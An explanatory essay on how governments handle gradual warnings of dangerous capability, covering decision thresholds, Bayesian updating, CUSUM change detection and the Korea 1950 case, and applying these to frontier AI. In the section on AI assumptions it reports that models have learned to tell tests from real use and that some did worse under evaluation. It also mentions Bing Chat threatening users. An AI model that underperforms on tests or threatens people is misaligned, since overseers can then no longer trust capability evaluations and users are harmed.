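# How governments respond to gradual warnings of dangerous technological capability, and how warning systems for frontier AI could be designed

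## What a warning signal is and how it leads to a decision

In the study of intelligence and security, warning means noticing a danger before it arrives and telling someone who can do something about it. Governments developed most of their warning methods for military attacks. The same problem arises when a rival state or a company slowly acquires a dangerous capability, such as a nuclear weapon, an engineered pathogen or an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to break into well-defended computer networks. The evidence tends to come in pieces, none of which is conclusive. A warning signal is one of these pieces, an observation that makes it more likely that a dangerous capability exists or is near.

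Suppose a government is watching a neighbouring state. In February a customs officer reports that a trading firm with no known customers has shipped high-grade cooling equipment across the border. In April an analyst notices that a dozen of the neighbour's best engineers have stopped publishing. In June a satellite image shows a large new building with its own power line. When the government asks about the building, the neighbour's foreign ministry says it is a civilian research centre. In September an informant repeats what his cousin told him about a special project. In December the building's electricity use doubles. Each of the five reports has an innocent explanation, and the ministry's answer may be true. That answer is a reassuring statement, meaning a public or private claim by a rival, a developer or an official that the capability is absent, harmless or under control. What should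 the government do in December, and should it have done the same in June?

### From observation to action

Five steps link the customs officer's note to anything the government does: observation, interpretation, communication, decision and action. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes a similar sequence in a CIA study under the name "fragile chain of warning", fragile because a break at any step can make the whole chain fail. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about 59% of the time.

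Customs officers, image analysts, inspectors, informants and sometimes employees of the company concerned are in a position to observe a warning sign. They can miss it because the rival hides it well or because nobody is looking for it. The intelligence scholar John Gentry adds an earlier step to the chain, in which officials plan what to collect, for example by choosing where to point a satellite. Proctor thinks this step may determine whether an agency can recognise weak signals at all.

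Analysts then have to work out what would explain both the cooling equipment and the silent engineers, which is difficult if the two reports are in different offices. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), American intelligence analysts were dispersed among the military services before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Analysts who see all the signs can also grow used to them. If an army holds a large exercise every year, a little more realistic each time, the signs of a coming attack begin to look normal to its neighbours.

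Briefers and agency heads are responsible for communicating warnings, which is harder than it sounds. Proctor complains that many warnings go out as a slide or a closing paragraph in a routine intelligence product, where the sender hopes the reader will notice them, and that such language is often meant more to protect the sender from later blame than to warn. He argues that recipients must both know they are being warned and believe the warning. He repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Convincing recipients is difficult for intelligence officers because professional norms in Western countries forbid them to recommend policy, and a warning persuasive enough to produce action comes close to doing so.

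Ministers, a head of government or a company's board decide how to respond to a warning. They may ask for more information, or accept the warning and still put off a response. The warning-response gap is the delay or failure between receiving a warning and acting on it. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines, among other things, how receptive officials are to warnings. A refusal to act is not a failure if somebody weighed the warning in time. Under the handbook of the US Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning system, a warning is successful if it enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing.

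Diplomats, sanctions officials, regulators or armed forces carry out the final step, action. They can fail because no plan exists, because allies disagree, or because the measure is too weak for its purpose. A CIA paper on strategic warning gives an example of what timely action might have achieved. If American leaders had accepted in November 1950 that Communist China was preparing a major offensive in Korea, they could have halted their own advance and prepared defences, which might have prevented the Chinese offensive altogether.

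### Signals, noise and what they are evidence of

The invented case lists five reports, but a real government receives thousands. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) made this problem central to *Pearl Harbor*, her study of the 1941 attack. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, yet the United States was still unready. Wohlstetter uses "signals" for signs that bear on the danger in question and "noise" for other material, which is irrelevant or suggests something else. She concluded, in a passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, that the failure came from "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, not from a lack of relevant ones. Messages that later readers took for unmistakable warnings of an air attack on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few were inconsistent with such an attack. A good deal of evidence also supported each of the wrong interpretations.

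In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. If that is right, a list of warnings that officials ignored before a disaster proves less than it seems to, because whoever compiles the list already knows which reports turned out to matter. To judge the officials fairly, one has to know what else they were dealing with and how often equally alarming reports had come to nothing.

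Signals can also be evidence of either capability, meaning what the neighbour could do, or intent, meaning what the neighbour plans to do. The cooling equipment, the building and the electricity are evidence of capability, while the informant's story, if true, may be evidence of intent. Writers on military intelligence have traditionally treated a threat as the combination of the two. Intent is usually harder to establish. Cynthia Grabo, whom Proctor calls arguably the most influential author on warning, held that warning had failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence. A task force for the Director of Central Intelligence observed in 1992 that there may be no decision to discover because a foreign leader has not yet made one. Deception is also most useful when it concerns intent. The CIA paper argues that because strategic warning is mainly about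 intention, its main concern must be the risk of being deceived.

Some scholars therefore advise governments to plan for what an opponent can do. Michael Handel, who studied surprise attack, thought this was always the safer course. It does protect better against surprise, but a government that responded to capability alone would have spent the whole Cold War in crisis. NATO and the Soviet Union both kept forces ready to fight throughout, including periods when neither had a credible near-term intent to attack. Capability is also hard to judge, and Grabo herself noted that nearly every Western nation had at some time grossly misjudged it.

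### Sudden attack and gradual growth

Proctor objects to the formula that adds capability to intent because it assumes that somebody intends something. The formula suits what one typology of surprise calls sudden hostile action, but not what it calls tectonic shifts, which arise from complex conditions and need no single decision-maker. A company that trains a dangerous AI system may intend only to sell it.

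Everybody also agrees in advance that a sudden attack, if it comes, is hostile. No official in Washington in 1941 would have needed persuading that bombs falling on a harbour were a threat. The open questions were whether, where and when an attack would come. There is no such prior agreement about gradual growth. Nobody has settled which purchase, building or test result would count as a threat, so officials have the same argument again with each new report.

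In a 1979 essay, Wohlstetter called such cases "slow Pearl Harbors", a term James Johnson and Robert Zarate discuss in *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (Washington Examiner, 2005). Each change "seems innocent enough", but the changes add up, and people can keep arguing even about the cumulative disaster. One of her cases was Britain in the 1930s, which was reluctant to see that Nazi Germany was using arms control agreements to slow British rearmament while speeding up its own through ambiguous violations. Hindsight makes the signals before a sudden attack look plain, but it helps much less with gradual changes. She recommended taking small changes seriously and answering them with proportionate counter-moves. That seems sensible where small counter-moves are available and carry few downsides, but a government that responds to every ambiguous step will respond to some that are innocent.

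Gradual growth also raises the question of who is supposed to be watching for it. Proctor divides the work of warning into four functions, derived from the different ways in which surprise comes about:

- *Exploratory warning* scans the whole field for dangers that nobody is yet tracking, and for changes in the known ones. It informs decisions about strategy and about where to spend money and attention. In the invented case, this is the analyst who wonders why the engineers went quiet.
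- *Transition warning* follows one identified danger as it moves from possible to probable. Analysts draw up indicators, events that must happen or very likely will happen before the danger arrives, and check them continually. It informs the decision to begin a planned response.
- *Dynamic warning* serves a crisis already under way, where speed and exact detail matter most: which site, which day, which unit.
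- *Explicit warning* is the act of telling a particular person with authority, in terms that he or she will understand and take seriously. It runs alongside the other functions at every stage.

Under this scheme, the government in the example of the neighbour's building is likely to have trouble moving from exploratory to transition warning, because someone must decide that this danger deserves its own list of indicators. Proctor reports wide agreement that a good indicator should be, among other things, unique to the danger it stands for. None of the five reports meets that standard, since a hospital supplier, for example, also buys cooling equipment.

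Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Defense Warning Network, built the scheme from published and official documents, background discussions with 11 people across the US intelligence agencies, and notes from a workshop. He offers it as a common vocabulary for further research and did not test whether agencies that divide the work this way give better warnings.

### Late action and false alarms

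The government in the example can err by acting too late, when the neighbour already has the capability or is so close to it that no response can work. It can also err by acting on a false alarm, a warning that meets the standard for action even though the danger is absent. If the building is a civilian research centre, sanctions would punish innocent people and an air strike would kill them.

Writers on warning disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed event is the worse error. Keith Clark, in a 1965 article that Proctor cites, thought that superiors forgive a false alarm much more readily than a failure to warn of something that happens. Others answer that repeated false alarms dull the reactions of analysts and policymakers, and that a leader who acted on a mistaken warning may suffer more ridicule than the expert who gave it. Clark's view is plausible for an analyst inside an agency,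 but much less so for a government that has bombed a laboratory because of a false alarm. Grabo described warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late", and errors are hard to count even afterwards. If a government applies pressure and no weapon ever appears, the pressure may have worked or there may never have been a weapon.

Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an analyst who must choose between alerting the decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on how likely the analyst thought the danger was beforehand, how fast the situation is changing, and whether the signals are independent. In the invented case, if the informant's cousin got his story from a newspaper article about the satellite image, the government has four separate reports and a fifth that repeats one of them.

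Waiting leaves less time to respond, and two periods matter in particular. Detection delay is the time between the start of a dangerous change and the moment the evidence for it meets a set standard. Lead time is the time a response needs, from decision to effect. Suppose the neighbour began work in January and needs twenty months to finish, and the evidence meets the government's standard only with the December report. The detection delay is then eleven months. If sanctions need ten months to work, they will take effect a month too late, even if ministers decide on them the day the report arrives.

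Lowering the standard of evidence would shorten the detection delay but produce more false alarms. Proctor describes a paradox in which warnings are ambiguous and less likely to prompt action while there is still ample room to decide, and much of that room has usually gone by the time analysts are confident enough to prompt action. He also warns against defining timely warning by a fixed number of months. A military attack may take months to prepare, whereas a response to an emerging technology can require research and budget decisions years ahead.

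### The vocabulary of frontier AI

The five reports would fit a large, secret AI data centre equally well. An outside observer might also see cooling equipment, engineers who stop publishing and a building with its own power line.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. These models are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings. A computer sets these automatically, adjusting them step by step as it processes enormous quantities of text and other data. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

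The computation that produces the settings is called a training run, and a large one can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually called computing power or "compute". They calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each average 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second will perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a hundred days. Compute interests governments because chips, buildings and electricity are physical things that can be counted before the model is finished. But it is only a loose measure of a model's ability, since better methods can get more ability from the same number of operations.

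People have to test a model to learn what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations, and the ones relevant here cover areas such as cyberattack, weapons and automated AI research. Success on a realistic task is fairly good evidence that the model has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

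Testers often summarise results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 50 per cent finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose, and a model with a long horizon in programming may have a shorter one in laboratory work.

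Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release. The first people to see warning signs in a frontier model are therefore usually the developer's employees, who can test the model and watch it work, while outsiders see little more than a building and its electricity supply. With a weapons programme abroad, the first observers on the government's side are its own customs officers and analysts. If a government dates the danger from a model's public release, it underestimates its detection delay by the length of time the company was already using the model.

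## How much evidence is enough, and how early the decision must come

By December the government in the example has five ambiguous reports. Whether they are enough depends on the action it is considering. A request to admit inspectors does very little harm if the suspicion is wrong, whereas an air strike may start a war.

### The cost of acting and the loss it averts

Meteorologists have a simple model of this kind of choice, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces to work from 1952 and 1977. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss from the danger, and p the probability that the danger is real, and suppose for now that acting prevents the whole loss. A government that acts bears the cost C whether or not the danger is real. A government that does nothing loses p × L on average. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when p × L is larger than C, or equivalently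 when p is larger than C/L.

Most measures prevent only part of the loss, and *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) works out this case. If a loss R remains after the government acts, acting costs C + p × R on average, and the condition becomes p > C/(L − R). The government should therefore act when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert.

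Suppose the neighbour's weapon would do 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the government uses to compare money and lives, and that any one of three measures would prevent all of it. A request for inspections costs 0.1 units, sanctions cost 5 and an air strike costs 70. The government should ask for inspections if the probability of that harm is above 0.1%, impose sanctions above 5%, and bomb only above 70%. Two governments with the same evidence may reach different decisions, since one may have more to lose. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the same rule to rain: if the chance of rain is 10%, people should take precautions if these cost less than 10% of the loss they would prevent, and everybody else should not.

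Under this rule, a false alarm is not necessarily a mistake. A government that always imposed sanctions at a probability just above 5% would find no weapon about nineteen times out of twenty, yet each decision would have been right if C really was 5. C has to include the harm to innocent people, the damage to relations with the neighbour, and the government's lost credibility when it next raises an alarm. An official who leaves these out will set C too low and act too often.

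Nobody can measure such costs precisely. The cost of sending peacekeepers is easier to estimate than the cost of a war, so *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests asking how high the ratio of the first to the second could go before intervention stopped being worthwhile. If officials agree on a probability of about 20%, they only need to judge whether the measure would cost less than a fifth of the loss it would avert.

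The threshold for sanctions may also rise while analysts collect evidence. Sanctions that start when the weapon is half built may avert only half as much harm, so the probability needed to justify them doubles from 5% to 10%.

### Adding up weak signals

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability for this comparison. She starts with the odds that a secret programme exists, as she judged them before any reports came in. For each report, she estimates how many times more likely it would be if the programme existed than if it did not. She multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Suppose her starting probability is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and she gives the five reports the modest ratios below.

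| Month | Report | Likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cooling equipment | 3 | 1.10 | 6% |
| April | Engineers stop publishing | 2 | 0.69 | 11% |
| June | Building with its own power line | 3 | 1.10 | 27% |
| September | Informant's story | 2 | 0.69 | 42% |
| December | Electricity use doubles | 2 | 0.69 | 60% |

Each report is at most three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Together, the reports multiply the odds by 72 and raise the probability that the programme exists from 2% to about 60%. Given the consequences assumed above for each action, the government should have asked for inspections before the first report arrived and imposed sanctions in February, but it should not have resorted to bombing in December. A government that required a 50% probability before acting would have done nothing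 until December.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each report adds new information. If the informant's story merely repeats the satellite image, the right ratio for September is 1, and the December figure drops to 42%. The foreign ministry's denial also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely an innocent government and a guilty one would each be to issue it. The starting odds matter most. After the same five reports, an analyst who began at 0.2% would reach about 13%, and one who began at 10% would reach 89%. Two competent officials with different starting odds can therefore read the same file, reason correctly, and disagree about whether to act.

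### Watching for a change that has not happened yet

In this calculation the programme either exists throughout or never does, but governments are more often watching for something that has not begun. Suppose an analyst adds the logarithms of the ratios each month, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. After ten quiet years, her total will be far below zero. If the neighbour then starts a programme, the new evidence will first have to cancel ten years of evidence that there was no programme.

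In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum procedure or CUSUM. It has four steps:

1. Write down in advance how likely each kind of monthly evidence is when nothing is going on, and how likely it is when a programme is under way.
2. Each month, divide the second probability by the first for whatever evidence came in, and take the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the month looked suspicious and negative if it looked innocent.
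3. Add the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen height, h.

If four months score +0.9, −0.4, −0.8 and +1.1, the sum goes to 0.9, then 0.5, then 0 (it would have been −0.3), then 1.1. Because the sum resets to zero instead of going negative, reassuring months can cancel evidence that has already built up but can't offset evidence that arrives later.

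The height h controls both kinds of error. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e<sup>h</sup> periods (here, months). *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the detection delay as roughly h divided by the average monthly score once the programme is running. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is small if a month with a programme looks much like a month without one.

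Suppose a government will tolerate one false alarm in 120 months. Then h is the natural logarithm of 120, or about 4.8. If the evidence supplies 0.4 units a month, meaning that a typical month's evidence is about one and a half times as likely with a programme as without one, detection takes 4.8/0.4, or about 12 months. The five reports in the table add up to 4.3 units, which is less than 4.8, so this government would still be waiting at the end of December.

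By the same arithmetic, the government could cut the delay from 12 months to about 6 by lowering its standard and accepting a false alarm roughly once a year instead of once a decade. Collecting evidence that was twice as informative would also halve the delay, without adding false alarms. With weaker evidence, at 0.1 units a month, detection at the original standard would take four years.

No other procedure would do much better than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to errors in AI-generated text, explains that meeting a given limit on false alarms requires a fixed amount of evidence, and each observation supplies only a limited amount. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews the mathematician Gary Lorden's 1971 result that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when the limit on false alarms is strict.

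### Where the assumptions fail for AI

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) credits Moustakides with a later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal. The proof applies only when observations are independent and the analyst knows precisely how they behave before and after the change. Frontier AI meets neither condition. A model's scores on different tests tend to rise together, so ten good results may carry little more information than two. Ordinary, harmless progress also raises scores every few months, so there is no stable baseline to compare with. Nobody has yet seen an AI system become catastrophically dangerous, so the analyst has to guess what the evidence would look like.

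When an analyst knows only that innocent behaviour lies somewhere within a range, the speed of detection depends on how far the dangerous pattern is from the innocent pattern most like it. That distance is shorter than the distance to a typical innocent pattern, so detection takes longer. Page's procedure also assumes that the change happens at once, but a capability that grows gradually provides almost no information in its first months.

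A model may behave differently during testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. In experiments, some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Such a model can lower the running sum just when it should be rising.

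So 12 months is closer to a best case than a forecast for evidence worth 0.4 units a month. The trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms remains under any assumptions, and it gets worse as a government watches more indicators. An office that follows twenty separate indicators, each averaging one false alarm every 120 months, can expect a false alarm about every six months.

### How far ahead of the danger the decision falls

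An alarm in month 12 helps only if there is still time to respond. Suppose a capability doubles every 4 months and a response takes 12 months from decision to effect. The capability will double three times in that period, so the government must decide when the capability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If detection also takes 12 months, the capability will double six times between the first usable evidence and the danger, so its growth must be detectable from one sixty-fourth of that level. In general, the fraction is 2<sup>−T/d</sup>, where T is the total delay and d is the doubling time.

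| Doubling time | Level at which to decide, if the response needs 12 months | Level from which growth must be detectable, with 12 months' detection delay as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 8 months | about 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 12 months | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose, for example, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 64 hours, or eight working days. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, ministers must decide while the best model can only handle tasks of one working day, and analysts must detect the trend while it can only handle tasks of one hour. At either point, a sceptic can truthfully tell ministers that no existing model is dangerous.

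A new law takes longer than 12 months. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a law took three years and the capability doubled every four months, a government would have to start when the capability was at about one five-hundredth of the dangerous level, and nobody would accept so low a level as a reason to legislate. If the government has prepared by putting the legal power and trained staff in place, and needs only four months to respond, it can wait until the capability reaches half the dangerous level.

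If growth is exponential and officials misjudge the dangerous level by a factor of two, their deadline moves by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time itself matters far more. The climb from one hour to 64 hours takes two years if the doubling time is four months, and four years if it is eight months.

There are limits to how far anyone can rely on a measured doubling time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That implies a doubling time of less than eight months over that year. But the figure covers only coding, and they also describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some tasks that look simple. Measurements also become unreliable once models can complete nearly all the test tasks.

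Even in the right field, a model with one eighth of the time horizon does not necessarily pose one eighth of the danger. An attack on a computer network may need all of a dozen steps to succeed, so harm could stay near zero through several doublings of the time horizon and then jump. Danger also depends on how often the model succeeds and how many attempts the attacker gets. A model that works one time in a hundred is useful to an attacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed, but much less so to one who gets a single attempt. The damage also depends on the defenders, who may be using the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

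The growth rate itself can also change. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) rightly points out that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever, but it also claimed that improvement had already slowed and that there was "plenty of time". Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues recorded continued gains, including in coding, and gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They consider it plausible that progress will plateau by 2030, or that it will accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A government that extrapolates from a single doubling time ignores both possibilities.

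### What waiting buys

The action rule compares acting now with never acting, but governments can usually also act later. Suppose a measure costs 20 units, would avert a loss of 100, and the probability of danger is 30%. The threshold is 20%, so under the rule the government should act, with an expected gain of 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10 units. Now suppose an inspection in six months will show whether the danger is real. A government that waits will pay for the measure only if it is, so its expected gain is 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24 units. Waiting is better by 14 units, even though the probability was already above the threshold. Economists call this advantage option value, or real option value.

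The advantage of waiting depends on the inspection being informative and on the measure still working in six months. If the chance that the measure will be too late by then is more than 58%, the government should act now. When the probability of danger is 60%, that threshold is only 17%. The case for waiting is therefore weaker when the evidence of danger is stronger or when the measure is more likely to come too late.

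In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against early restrictions. They would reject most of the arithmetic above, because they think a useful probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions, or the wrong of limiting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

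Narayanan and Kapoor separate two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. More observation is unlikely to settle a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues goals its makers did not intend, is like uncertainty about the asteroid. If they are right, research is very useful and it is sensible to wait for its results.

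Meanwhile they would spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Many such measures are what they call "no regret" policies, useful whatever AI turns out to do. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restricting access to powerful models would gain a few months at most. Developers publish the settings of some very capable models for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The essay cites the American export controls on encryption software, which the government eventually abandoned. Those controls would have held back a technology that online banking now depends on.

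The objection about probabilities is stronger against expensive measures than cheap ones. If one forecaster gives a danger a 1% probability and another gives it 50%, they will disagree about a measure that is justified only if the probability exceeds 20%, but agree about one that is justified above 0.1%. A few extra months of warning are of little use if nobody acts on them, but four more months would help a government that needs 12 to prepare its hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks.

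### Options that can disappear

The numerical case for waiting assumed that the government could still act later. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts this for AI. He asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. He considers a regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. He lists 15 developments that would undermine this regime and rates how easily governments could undo each.

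| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new training paradigms and gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can operate and copy themselves without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
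| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Governments' ability to control a dangerous model drops most once somebody has trained it, because training is far easier to control than later use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a few. The settings of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted its model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived.

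Algorithmic progress weakens the regime more slowly, by reducing the computation developers need each year for the same capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in about four years at the low rate, or in a little over one year at the high rate. The window may therefore stay open for several years or close within one budget cycle.

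Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning would have applied five years ago and will still apply in five years, so it cannot help them choose a date. His reversibility ratings are also one researcher's judgement. He does establish that some losses are easier to reverse than others. A state that refuses inspection this year can agree to it next year, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

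Early action can close off options as well. A licensing system gives officials and companies a reason to keep it, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of the state's power over what people may build and publish. Several of Barnett's proposals are modest, such as tracking chips and paying for research on monitoring them. Others, such as restricting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, would burden people who have done nothing dangerous.

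### How high to set the bar

Bengio and colleagues call this predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks emerges, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. The phrase comes from the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to governments lacking information that developers have. Commercial pressure and slow institutions make it harder to respond even when evidence exists. The 2026 edition does not recommend how to resolve the dilemma.

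*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to the demand that regulation wait for a high standard of evidence, because the available evidence is biased. For example, according to the paper, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and companies with a stake in the outcome fund or employ many of them. A long run without disasters can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986.

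They compare the calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it proves less than they suggest. Tobacco and carbon dioxide are famous because the danger was real, while cases in which an industry asked for more evidence and there turned out to be no danger are less well remembered.

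Casper and colleagues make a useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive limits, but it is a reason to introduce process requirements sooner, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It accepts that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork as a result.

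The action rule supports the distinction, because a measure that imposes little burden needs only a small probability of danger to justify it. The rule also requires stronger evidence for more burdensome policies, which is consistent with the article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors that asked for a high evidentiary standard before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise that article, but the disagreement is about which policies are burdensome.

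There is little disagreement left about reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions, want transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protections. So does Barnett, who wants governments to be able to stop frontier training altogether. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, take a position in between and recommend much the same list. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the state's ability to regulate, because they think this takes too long to begin once the danger is plain. They also think the burden on companies would be negligible, which is more plausible for a whistleblower channel than for the mandatory pre-release testing they recommend.

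If such measures doubled the information reaching a government, from 0.4 to 0.8 units a month, its detection delay would fall from 12 months to 6. If preparation also cut the response time from 12 months to 6, the total delay would fall from 24 months to 12. With a four-month doubling time, growth would then have to be detectable from one eighth of the dangerous level instead of one sixty-fourth.

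## Why officials delay even when they take a warning seriously

Detecting a threat sooner is no use if ministers then put off the decision, as they often do even when they believe the warning. George and Holl trace part of the reason to how people detect signals. Whether observers recognise a signal depends on how strong it is against the background noise, what they expect to see, and what they stand to gain or lose by recognising it. In the example of the neighbour's building, a better satellite would strengthen the signal and a briefing on past weapons programmes might change expectations, but neither would change what a minister stands to gain or lose. A minister who accepts that the neighbour is building a weapon has to confront the neighbour, find money and persuade allies, and can put all of this off by calling the evidence unclear.

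George and Holl also describe a conflict over timing. Most responses work better the earlier they start, but decision-makers prefer to postpone them because waiting keeps their options open and the danger may pass without any action. Officials who receive an early warning have more time to act, but they can use that time to delay, and a reassuring statement from the neighbour gives them a respectable reason to wait.

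### Korea, 1950

George and Holl use the Korean War as their case. Soviet troops had occupied the north of Korea and American troops the south since 1945, and by early 1949 the Americans were preparing to leave. That February, CIA analysts estimated that withdrawal "would probably in time be followed by an invasion". The State Department, the Navy and the Air Force agreed, according to the CIA's *Baptism by Fire*, a collection of essays and declassified documents. The Army, which had long wanted to bring its troops home, disagreed and called an invasion possible but not probable. The troops left in June 1949. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence line in Asia that excluded Korea.

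North Korea's preparations were easy to see by the spring of 1950 (Rose, 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). On 10 May the South Korean defence ministry told a press conference that northern troops were massing at the border. In June there were reports that the North was clearing civilians from the border area, reserving all transport for the military, and moving infantry and armour south. In *Current Capabilities of the Northern Korean Regime*, an estimate dated 19 June and based on information up to 15 May, CIA analysts called the North "a firmly controlled Soviet Satellite". They thought it could seize parts of the South but could not destroy the southern government without Soviet or Chinese help. They expected Moscow to withhold that help because it did not want a general war. North Korea invaded six days later, on 25 June.

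All three of George and Holl's factors worked against the warning. American officers had been reporting since October 1946 that the North meant to attack, and by late 1949 such reports were almost routine. On 30 December 1949 General Charles Willoughby, the intelligence chief in Tokyo, forwarded reports that the North would invade in March or April. He added that he thought this unlikely, and no invasion came in either month. As for expectations, Washington believed that only Moscow could order an invasion and would do so only as a prelude to world war. This was partly right, since the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, had asked for and received Stalin's approval, but Stalin did not intend a world war.

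Recognising the signal would also have forced Truman's officials to decide whether to defend a country that their troops had just left and that Acheson had placed outside the line. Sending troops back, supplying heavy weapons or declaring that the United States would fight would each have reopened a settled policy. Supplying heavy weapons was also dangerous because South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, talked of uniting the country by force. After the invasion, officials could no longer postpone the decision. Truman authorised air and naval operations within 48 hours and ground troops on 30 June, so in less than a week he reversed a policy that his government had not reconsidered in a year of warnings.

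An earlier declaration that the United States would resist might have prevented the Korean War. In *Dean Rusk interviewed by Thomas Schoenbaum and Tom Ganschow* (1985), Rusk, who was the assistant secretary responsible for the region, said that American conduct had played some part in persuading the North Koreans and the Russians that the United States would not resist. That is plausible, but it is a participant's judgement 35 years later, and there is no way to test it.

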